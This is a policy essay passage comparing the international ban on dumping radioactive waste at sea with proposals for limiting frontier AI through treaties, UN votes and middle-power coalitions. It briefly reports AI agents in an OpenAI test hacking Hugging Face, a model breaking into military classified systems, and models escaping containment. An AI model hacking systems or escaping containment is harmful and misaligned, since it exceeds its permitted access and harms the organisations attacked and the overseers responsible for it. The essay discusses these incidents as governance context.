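For eleven years Russia was the only party with a legal right to dump, and there is no report that it did so after October 1993. The treatment plants explain only part of this restraint. The *Landysh* began work in 2000, four years after the date by which Russia had said it could stop dumping, so for most of the 1990s the navy must have managed with storage and whatever treatment it could improvise. Russia also wanted Japanese money for the plant, and another filmed release would have put that money at risk.

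The Russian navy faced much less pressure from unions and voters than the British government had, so foreign governments instead made it cheaper for Russia to stop dumping. The arrangement was rather unfair to Japan, which paid to stop its neighbour's dumping, but it probably cost less than years of protest and lost fish sales would have. It also gave foreign engineers and officials a reason to visit the shipyard, which the treaty did not.

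### The states that let the deadline pass

Belgium, Britain, China and France had abstained alongside Russia in November 1993. Under the 100-day rule, silence counted as consent.

On 2 December 1993, 80 days before the deadline for objections, the transport minister Steven Norris told Parliament that the British government was considering "what declarations may need to be made" (Hansard, 1993). Belgium and France indicated that they accepted the ban, Britain and China followed, and none of the four objected before the deadline.

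In theory, objecting was the prudent choice for a government that was unsure, because it could not object after the deadline. It could then escape the ban only by leaving the whole treaty, on six months' notice, or by persuading two thirds of a later meeting to lift the ban. Objecting also had precedents. Japan, for instance, had refused an earlier set of annex amendments in 1980 without becoming an outcast.

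A government could also accept a ban with an exception instead of rejecting it outright. Australia declared on 15 February 1994 that it accepted the ban on industrial waste adopted at the same meeting, but kept the option of dumping jarosite, a residue from zinc refining, until the end of 1997 at the latest. Britain could have tried to keep a similar option for its boilers.

Objecting would have done a government more political damage in February 1994 than a year earlier. IMO sends every objection to all parties as a public document. Any government that lodged one would have joined Russia, a few months after the release in the Sea of Japan, and would have had to explain why it needed a right it was not using. The 15-year clause already kept Britain and France from dumping in the north-east Atlantic, and Belgium had no plans to resume. China does not appear in the IAEA's national totals and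 was not known to have dumped radioactive waste at sea.

Under the 100-day rule, Britain had to act to stay out of the ban, so ministers had to decide by a fixed date whether a hypothetical saving on boilers was worth a public quarrel. If the ban had needed each government's signature, Britain could have put the question off indefinitely without consequence. Russia, which had full tanks and a real use for the exemption, objected. The rule therefore separated the abstainers fairly well by how much they needed to dump.

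Britain and France also gave up the regional exit clause in 1998, several years before either could have used it, when the north-east Atlantic governments agreed on Decision 98/2. OSPAR describes the decision as reconfirming the total ban on dumping low- and intermediate-level waste in the region.

### The review that was due in 2019

No government used the scientific review promised in 1993 to reopen the question of the ban. By October 2015, no party had expressed any interest in changing the rules so that dumping could resume, according to IMO's *Revised guidance on de minimis concept for radioactive waste adopted* (2015).

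The parties carried out the review themselves and finished it early, at their September 2016 meeting. IMO's *Governments reaffirm commitment to protect marine environment* (2016) reports that they agreed they had met the requirement and confirmed that the ban would stay. Annex I did not change. The next review is due by February 2044.

The parties set themselves an easy task, because the clause requires them only to "complete a scientific study", in the words of the resolution published by IMO. They met it by reviewing studies that others had already completed. IMO's announcement gives no new estimate of the risk and reports no finding that dumping was more dangerous than the experts of 1985 believed. The available evidence suggested that it was less dangerous. The final report of the NEA's Atlantic research programme, in 1995, found no evidence of harmful effects and put the dose to the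 public at 0.002% of the recommended limit, according to OSPAR's chronology. If that limit is 1 mSv a year, the dose is 0.02 microsieverts a year, a fortieth of Holliday's estimate.

A government could have taken that figure to the 2016 meeting and argued that the scientific case for the ban had grown weaker. It would have needed the votes of two thirds of the parties present, and would then have faced opposition from the same ports and unions as before. The London Protocol of 1996, in force since 2006 and meant to replace the older treaty, was another obstacle. It reverses the older treaty's method by allowing governments to dump only the materials on a short list, and only if their radioactivity is below the exempt level. A state that belongs to both treaties would have to get both changed.

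The comparison of sea and land disposal that the parties had asked for in 1985 was therefore still missing. Its absence mattered less than it would have in 1993, because nobody was proposing to act on such a comparison. But the ban survived its first review because nobody challenged it, and nobody yet knows how the parties would respond if a government with a serious scientific case asked them to lift it.

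### How much "no report" proves

IMO also stated in 2015 that no deliberate dumping by parties had been reported since the ban began. This is encouraging, but a lack of reports does not prove that no dumping took place. Official reports available in 1990 also showed no deliberate dumping by parties over the previous seven years, although the Soviet Union was dumping in two oceans during that time.

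What has happened to the waste is better evidence. Britain has kept its retired submarines afloat in dockyards, the United States buries its reactor compartments in Washington State, and Russia has dismantled most of its old submarines with foreign money and foreign visitors. A government that wanted to dump in secret would have to hide both the ship and the missing waste. This would be easier with small amounts of liquid waste than with reactors, so confidence in the ban should be highest for reactors, which matter most.

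Accidents have continued. In August 2003 the Russian submarine *K-159* sank in the Barents Sea while under tow to a dismantling yard, killing nine people. The used fuel in its reactors is still on the seabed, but the sinking did not break the ban because it was accidental.

### Pipes, tunnels and Fukushima

The ban also doesn't cover waste that reaches the sea from land. Sjoblom and Linsley noted in 1994 that discharges into rivers and from the coast were now the only legal way for waste to enter the sea. The main international document on such discharges was the Montreal Guidelines of 1985, which are recommendations. They call for an end to pollution but not to every small release of a harmful substance, though some regional treaties are stricter.

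The ban did not cover waste discharged through pipelines from land, which made it easier to accept. Britain and France both ran reprocessing plants with pipelines into the sea, and neither would have agreed to close them in 1993.

Since August 2023 the gap has been the subject of a dispute about the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, where three reactors melted down in 2011. The operator, TEPCO, has stored more than a million tonnes of contaminated water there. It removes most of the radioactive substances, but not tritium, which is chemically part of the water. TEPCO dilutes the treated water with seawater and releases it through a tunnel that opens about a kilometre offshore. The yearly limit is 22 TBq of tritium, and the work will take about thirty years. In 2023 the IAEA found that the plan was consistent with international safety standards and that its expected effect on people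 and the environment was negligible.

The yearly limit is higher than the total of 15 TBq that Japan dumped in the Pacific, but tritium does much less damage per becquerel than most of what was in those drums, so the comparison is a poor guide to danger. If TEPCO loaded the same water onto a tanker and pumped it out at the same spot, Japan would have to show that the water's radioactivity was below the exempt level. Japan says that the treaties on dumping do not apply because the water leaves through a tunnel from the shore.

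Critics, including the Chinese government, rely on the definition of dumping, which covers disposal from vessels, aircraft, platforms "or other man-made structures at sea". They argue that a tunnel under the seabed is such a structure. They can add that the treaty's opening articles refer to all sources of marine pollution. Japan replies that the tunnel is part of a plant on land and that the law of the sea treats discharges from land separately.

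Japan has the stronger argument on whether its release through a tunnel counts as dumping. Sellafield's pipeline also runs out under the sea, and the parties did not treat its discharges as dumping during the decade of debate over the moratorium. If the outlet of a tunnel counted as a structure at sea, so would the outfalls of many coastal power stations, including some in China. The critics have a stronger case on consent, because Japan's neighbours had no vote on the release, just as the islanders had no vote on dumping the drums.

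The parties have not settled whether the release is dumping, and they have not amended either treaty to cover it. Their 2024 agenda included the interpretation of the two treaties and a separate item on radioactive waste, according to the IMO's report of the meeting. The dispute has had more effect on trade. China stopped buying Japanese seafood when the release began, partly reopened its market in June 2025, and closed it again that November during a quarrel with Japan over Taiwan.

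## What the case suggests for limits on frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. Most of their developers are in the United States and China. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion article, puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* reports that the United States and China together released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries released 13. Dumping was similarly concentrated in 1982, when Britain accounted for 80% of the radioactivity dumped in the north-east Atlantic.

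The United States and China therefore correspond to the dumping states. The line between states with and without AI developers is less sharp than it was for dumping, because France and Canada have smaller developers, Mistral and Cohere. Governments without a frontier developer may also want one later, whereas Nauru and Ireland had no wish to dump waste.

### Six conditions compared

Six conditions helped the non-practising states to end sea dumping. Frontier AI fully meets none of them.

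| Condition | Radioactive waste, 1983–1993 | Frontier AI, late 2026 | Met for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A treaty that binds the practising states and that a majority can amend | London Convention, with a two-thirds rule and a right to object | No comparable treaty; General Assembly resolutions only recommend | No |
| An affordable substitute | Storage and burial on land | Less capable models, for some uses | In part |
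| Small economic and military stakes | Cheaper disposal, including of old submarines | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a lead in cyber operations | No |
| No benefit to the non-practising states | Fishing communities gained nothing | Most governments want access to the models | No |
| Workers able to refuse | A few unions controlled the railways, docks and ship | Letters and resignations | Barely |
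| Activity that outsiders can observe | Western ships left public ports; Soviet naval ships did not | Data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not | In part |

### Consent given in advance

Britain and the other dumping states had accepted that a majority could tighten the London Convention's lists when they joined it, so their opponents in 1983 did not have to persuade them to join a new agreement.

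No treaty gives a majority that power over frontier AI. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States is wary of joining any such treaty. In February 2026, as AP (2026) reported, the American delegate Lauren Lovelace told the General Assembly that her government "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies".

The London Convention's first annexes prohibited little that the nuclear states wanted to do, which made it easy for them to join. An AI treaty could similarly begin with a short list of prohibitions that every developer already accepts and a procedure for adding to the list. American negotiators would presumably foresee that the list could grow to include things the United States wants to do, and demand a veto, or at least a right to object like the one Russia used.

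The closest official proposal so far is for an international institution. On 21 September 2026 the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal with twenty other leaders. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders ask UN member states to explore creating a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments "when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

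The IAEA's definition of high-level waste determined what the London Convention prohibited, which makes the comparison apt in a way Støre may not have had in mind. A body that defined dangerous capabilities would have similar influence if a treaty attached a consequence to them. The leaders proposed no consequence beyond a meeting. They also did not specify the thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set their own thresholds for extra caution, according to The Korea Times, but they have no common benchmark comparable to the IAEA's definition.

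### What the practising states would give up

In the early 1980s the US Navy expected to save roughly $90 million or more by sinking its old submarines instead of burying their reactors. American technology companies were expected to invest some $650 billion in AI in 2026, according to *With China and the US locked in an AI race*, an opinion article published in Mint that February. That is several thousand times as much, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a limit on the most capable models would not eliminate the whole investment. The article argues that the White House is reluctant to adopt rules that might slow AI down because so much of the American economy depends on it.

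The military stakes are also higher with frontier AI. Sea disposal was convenient for navies but gave no country an advantage in war. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* cites the head of the US Cyber Command as confirming that Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, broke into almost all of the command's classified systems within hours. A government that believes this will want such a model and worry about a rival having one.

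States have mostly kept military uses out of their AI agreements, much as the London Convention exempted naval vessels. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at a forum in New York called for negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons to begin that November, according to the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, on its page for Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In November, governments put off UN discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to a Russian regional news report, 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

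Land storage could replace dumping at sea because the waste's owners only needed it out of the way. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, offers a substitute for AI as well. He argues that companies can build controllable tools that advance science and cure diseases without racing to replace people. Such tools may be enough for a hospital, but they are less likely to satisfy a government that wants better AI than its rivals have. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else and meant to stay there, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). A weaker model is no substitute for a government that wants a lead, although a limit that held back both countries equally would leave the American lead roughly where it was.

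### Governments that want the product

The people of Galicia and Kiribati stood to gain nothing from the dumping, so their governments could oppose it without giving anything up. Most governments that worry about frontier AI also want to use it, so they would have to give something up to limit it.

In June 2026 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced American models, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Three months earlier, in a joint statement published by the Norwegian government (2026), Canadian and Norwegian ministers agreed to explore expanding their access to computing capacity and working together on frontier models built with safety in mind. The prime ministers of both countries then signed the September appeal, which asks for stronger oversight "without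 widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

A government can want today's models for its hospitals and still object to the development of far more dangerous ones, just as a country that used medical isotopes could object to dumping. Sharing in the benefits does not amount to consent. But it weakens the complaint that benefits are shared unequally, which was one of the coalition's three main arguments against dumping, and it gives the states developing frontier AI access they can withhold.

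The US government has already shown that it can withhold access to frontier models. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models. According to Persuasion, this forced the company to disable both. The European Council on Foreign Relations warns that dependence on either power invites coercion, and says that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand concessions on trade and regulation from Britain. Britain had no comparable leverage over Spain in the 1983 dispute over dumping.

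### Who could refuse, and who could see

The seamen's boycott stopped the 1983 operation because a few unions controlled every route to the ship. AI developers also depend on their employees, some of whom have spoken out. In July 2026 a group of employees published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Korea Times reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon later resigned, citing what he saw as the industry's disregard for the risk that AI could annihilate humanity.

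The seamen, by contrast, kept their jobs and refused one cargo. Work continues after a letter, and a company can replace a researcher who resigns. For a comparable effect, enough engineers at several companies would have to refuse to train a particular model, including engineers in China, which has no independent unions. Persuasion's essay accuses the leading companies of cutting humans out of AI development. If that continues, a refusal will matter less each year.

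States may be better placed than workers to use a bottleneck. The Dutch company ASML, for example, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. The Dutch prime minister signed the September appeal, but restricting those machines would go much further, and the Netherlands would risk American retaliation.

Some dumping at sea was easy to observe and some was not, and the same is true of AI development. Greenpeace could follow a British dumping ship, but nobody outside the Soviet Union saw its navy dumping reactors. A large data centre is about as hard to hide as a ship, because it needs land, power and cooling. The work done inside it is easier to hide, as the Soviet dumping was, since a company can train a model, or use one to help design the next, without anybody outside knowing. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states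 can constrain frontier development in ways that inspectors can verify and independent auditors can check. Even if they are right that this is technically possible, the auditors still need to be let in. Until October 2026 the American government blocked laboratories in the United States from giving the AI Security Institute, an official British body and so part of a close ally's government, early access to models for safety testing.

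### Why the lesson might carry over

The western states stopped dumping radioactive waste in the Atlantic more than ten years before a ban bound them, although the prospects could also have looked discouraging in the spring of 1983. On this view, the lack of an AI treaty is a problem for a later stage. Even without a treaty, a recorded vote against an activity can help people who already want to restrain it in the states that practise it, as the 1983 vote helped the British unions. For AI in the United States, those people would include legislators, customers and employees.

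A vote could also shift the burden of proof towards developers, as the 1985 resolution shifted it towards the dumping states. The leaders who signed the September appeal want mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, which would make developers responsible for producing evidence. This is more workable than the 1985 version because a developer can pass a defined test. Aguirre would go further and require companies to guarantee that their systems are safe and controllable before developing them. That guarantee would be as hard to give as the proof of harmlessness that the parties asked about in 1985.

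Pauses are easier to agree on than bans. Spain won a majority for a halt pending a review when there was no two-thirds majority for a prohibition. An article in The Korea Times proposes a similar slowdown for AI, to allow time to build checks against covert development, independent assessment of dangerous capabilities, and joint monitoring of incidents. Governments could tie the length of the pause to those three tasks, as the parties tied theirs to a list of their own in 1985.

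An incident can also change a government's position when arguments have not, as the Russian release of October 1993 changed Japan's. In the summer of 2026, during a test run by the American developer OpenAI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September the UN's scientific panel on AI cited the hack when it warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common testing standards, according to Aguirre's institute. British ministers defended sea dumping to the end, whereas some of the people building frontier AI are asking for outside rules. This gives a coalition of states allies that the opponents of dumping never had.

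### Why it might not

The states dumping waste were not competing with each other, so Britain gained no advantage by continuing after the Netherlands stopped in 1982. But an AI developer that continues while others pause moves ahead of them, so the incentive to refuse a pause grows as more countries join it. According to Mint, Washington and Beijing can each use the other's progress as an excuse not to slow down. A vote by states outside the AI race does not change that incentive unless it applies to both countries at once.

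Partial success would also achieve less with frontier AI than with dumping. Each drum kept on land reduced the risk to the sea proportionally, so stopping Britain alone would have achieved most of what the coalition wanted in the Atlantic. If the main danger from AI comes from the most capable model anywhere, stopping nine developers out of ten may only delay that danger. This reasoning applies more to a loss of human control than to ordinary harms such as fraud, where fewer dangerous models would mean fewer crimes.

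The ten years between the first vote and the ban did little damage, because Britain had already stopped dumping and the drums could be kept in storage. Campaigners for limits on AI have a far shorter timetable. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to prohibit the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI and to enforce the prohibitions. According to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, the call's signatories wanted an international agreement by the end of 2026, about fifteen months after the launch.

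These objections apply most strongly to a halt in frontier development and much less to independent testing, incident reporting or rules for containing models during tests. A company loses little of its lead by reporting that a model escaped, and each company that complies makes the world somewhat safer even if another refuses.

### The attempts so far

The Global Call for AI Red Lines has grown from more than 200 prominent signatories and 70 organisations at its launch to over 300 signatories and 90 organisations now. Its organisers cite the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. Governments, however, spent the fifteen months on a scientific panel, a dialogue and a series of declarations, none of which prohibits anything.

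In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance by consensus, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Six months later, when the Assembly appointed the panel's forty members, the United States forced a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 to 2, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Most American allies voted in favour, as did China.

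It looks like the isolation that Britain's defence officials feared in 1988, but the Assembly asked much less of the United States than the parties had asked of Britain. The panel reviews existing research and reports once a year. Britain itself had wanted a review of that kind in 1983, to which Spain added a halt. The General Assembly created a review without a halt, and the United States voted even against that. (Spain was involved this time as well, having led the negotiations on the panel with Costa Rica.)

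The dialogue also cannot change anyone's obligations. Unlike a Consultative Meeting, it has no annexes to amend. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* explains that the dialogue's second meeting, in New York in 2027, is to lead to consultations on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a review of an earlier UN agreement on digital policy.

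The second recorded vote went quite differently. On 24 November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft on support for the panel and the dialogue by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives 47. China, India and Brazil voted in favour. The United States, Britain and the European Union objected, and Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland and Norway were among those that voted against. The Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

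The London Convention's rule requires the votes of two thirds of those present. Under that rule, the draft would have needed at least 119 votes, and it fell 40 short. Even if adopted, it would not have limited anyone's models. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy representative at the UN, said the draft's purpose was to widen developing countries' access to the technology and prevent a few companies and states from monopolising it, according to CNews. Some opponents had narrow reasons. Canada called its objections mainly procedural, and Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text tried to influence a separate UN process before governments had discussed the substance. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue.

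The vote shows that the potential coalition for limiting frontier AI is much less united than the one that ended dumping, in which Kiribati, Spain and the Nordic states all wanted the same thing from Britain. The governments that speak most firmly about controlling frontier models are often not the ones that vote for a larger UN role. The prime ministers of Norway, Canada and Australia signed the September appeal, but all three countries opposed the November draft. Many developing countries regard exclusion from AI as the more pressing problem, so an appeal that offered them only restrictions would probably not win a majority, let alone two thirds of the vote.

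The September appeal is closer in spirit to the 1983 motion, and some of the same countries are behind it. The leaders of Spain, Ireland and every Nordic state except Sweden signed at the launch. The 22 original signatories represented the European Commission and twenty countries, including Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The American and Chinese leaders were not among them. By late October more than 30 leaders had endorsed the appeal. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it on launch day, together with the panel's first brief on the risks of losing control of AI, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). But the appeal is an open letter between governments, so no country has had to vote against it and explain why, which was the purpose of Spain's roll call.

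In November President Emmanuel Macron of France tried a different combination and had companies sign beside governments. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists among the first signatories of the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Google, Meta and xAI are not on NTV's list. Developers agree to disclose known risks, provide ways of shutting their models down, and accept evaluations that cover misuse and loss of control. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gives no timetable and no penalties. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that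 the text lacks enforcement power.

The summer's hack evidently helped bring two dozen leaders and several companies to sign texts that they might not have signed in the spring. Its effect on Washington is harder to see. In September, six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that has no formal means of enforcement, and in October the administration lifted its block on early access for the British institute. Both steps keep decisions under American control. At the Security Council in September, the American representative still opposed global governance of AI and shifting responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews, and two months later the United States voted against the Russian draft.

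China's stated position is nearly the opposite. At the same Security Council meeting, it called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that the opposing view would serve attempts by "some major powers" to preserve their superiority through monopoly. China risks little by saying this while American opposition prevents any agreement. Mint doubts that leadership on safety will come from Beijing, given President Xi Jinping's ambition to lead the world in technology. Still, one of the two practising states has publicly accepted the principle of limits, and non-practising states could test its sincerity by proposing a specific limit.

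### Coalitions with a market to offer

These governments cannot outvote the United States in any body whose decisions bind it, so several authors have looked for other leverage. They usually call these countries middle powers, meaning states with large economies but no frontier AI developer that matches those of the two leading countries.

According to the summary in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr want these states to open their combined market only to companies that test their models before release and submit to independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union as possible partners. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and would agree on red lines for frontier AI in time for a summit in Geneva in June 2027. Aguirre likewise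 wants countries to exclude companies that do not meet basic safety requirements.

Conditional market access is the proposal that most resembles the union boycott. It needs no treaty and no American consent, and it threatens the companies with the loss of foreign customers, whom businesses investing hundreds of billions of dollars can't easily do without. Unlike the seamen, the coalition would be refusing something its own members want, and any member that gave in would get the models while the others went without.

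Making market access depend on tests of the models a company sells would also miss the models it doesn't sell. A developer might keep its most capable model for internal research and sell only weaker ones that pass every test. To close that gap, governments would have to make access depend on all of a company's conduct, including what it does in laboratories in the United States. They would then need the inspections that the US government has been reluctant to allow.

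Any such coalition would have to centre on the European Union, but not all of its officials see the need for one. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed the September appeal for stronger oversight. In October the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's existing AI Act was enough to address risks from rogue AI systems.

Other proposals for middle powers aim instead to secure their access to AI and their technological independence. The European Council on Foreign Relations wants the EU to start a club that shares the cost of building advanced AI, with guaranteed access to frontier models as the first priority. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but that together they can preserve some technological independence. If such a club succeeded, its members would be less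 exposed to American pressure and could impose conditions more freely. But they would also become practising states with their own developers to protect, which could make them less willing to accept limits. France went on defending its right to dump radioactive waste at sea long after it had stopped doing so.

### Experts who disagree about the risk

The reviewers of the 1980s largely agreed that the risk to any one person was tiny, whereas AI researchers disagree about how large the risk is. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on AI. Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that advanced AI could end humanity within thirty years. In October 2026, he and Bengio were among about 400 scientists who called for an international body to oversee containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents. LeCun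 did not sign. According to the news report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026), he has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk.

Both sides can therefore cite the dumping ban accurately. Supporters of limits can say it shows that governments can act on incomplete evidence, and that a ban can turn out to be quite bearable even when the states engaged in the practice call it irrational. Opponents can reply that the majority banned a practice that experts thought nearly harmless, never made the comparison with land disposal that it had asked for, and adopted the ban in a form that lets a minority keep it in place indefinitely.

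We can learn little about limits on AI from the dumping case without an estimate of the risk from AI. The 1985 Expert Panel expected past dumping to cause 1,000 deaths or cases of severe harm over 10,000 years. If the chance of AI killing everyone were one in a million, far below Hinton's figure, the expected toll among eight billion people would be 8,000 deaths. On that arithmetic, a government that thought the dumping risk worth preventing should take even a very sceptical estimate of the AI risk seriously.

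But the panel's figures deserve more confidence than Hinton's, because other scientists could check each model in the chain that produced them, whereas Hinton's figure is a personal judgement. No comparable chain leads from an AI model's test results to a probability of extinction, and multiplying a guessed probability by eight billion people doesn't refute someone who thinks the true probability is zero.

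The consequences of a mistaken ban also differ. If the critics of the dumping ban are right, governments have spent somewhat more on burying waste than they needed to. A mistaken ban on frontier AI could delay medical treatments and other benefits for people who badly need them. The British government cites AI's potential in treating cancer and dementia. Sea dumping mattered little to the countries that practised it, so they gave up little by stopping. The success of precaution in that case is therefore weak evidence for precaution where countries would have to give up a lot.

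The disagreement makes some measures easier to defend than others. LeCun did not sign the letter that asked for better containment and a public record of what went wrong, but his diagnosis of engineering failures is a reason to want both. These measures would also produce evidence that might eventually bring the two camps to agree. Evidence would matter more here than it did at sea, where Spain and Ireland would have objected to the drums at almost any level of risk. Many governments have no settled objection to frontier AI, and their position could change with the evidence. They would need to review it far more often than every 25 years.
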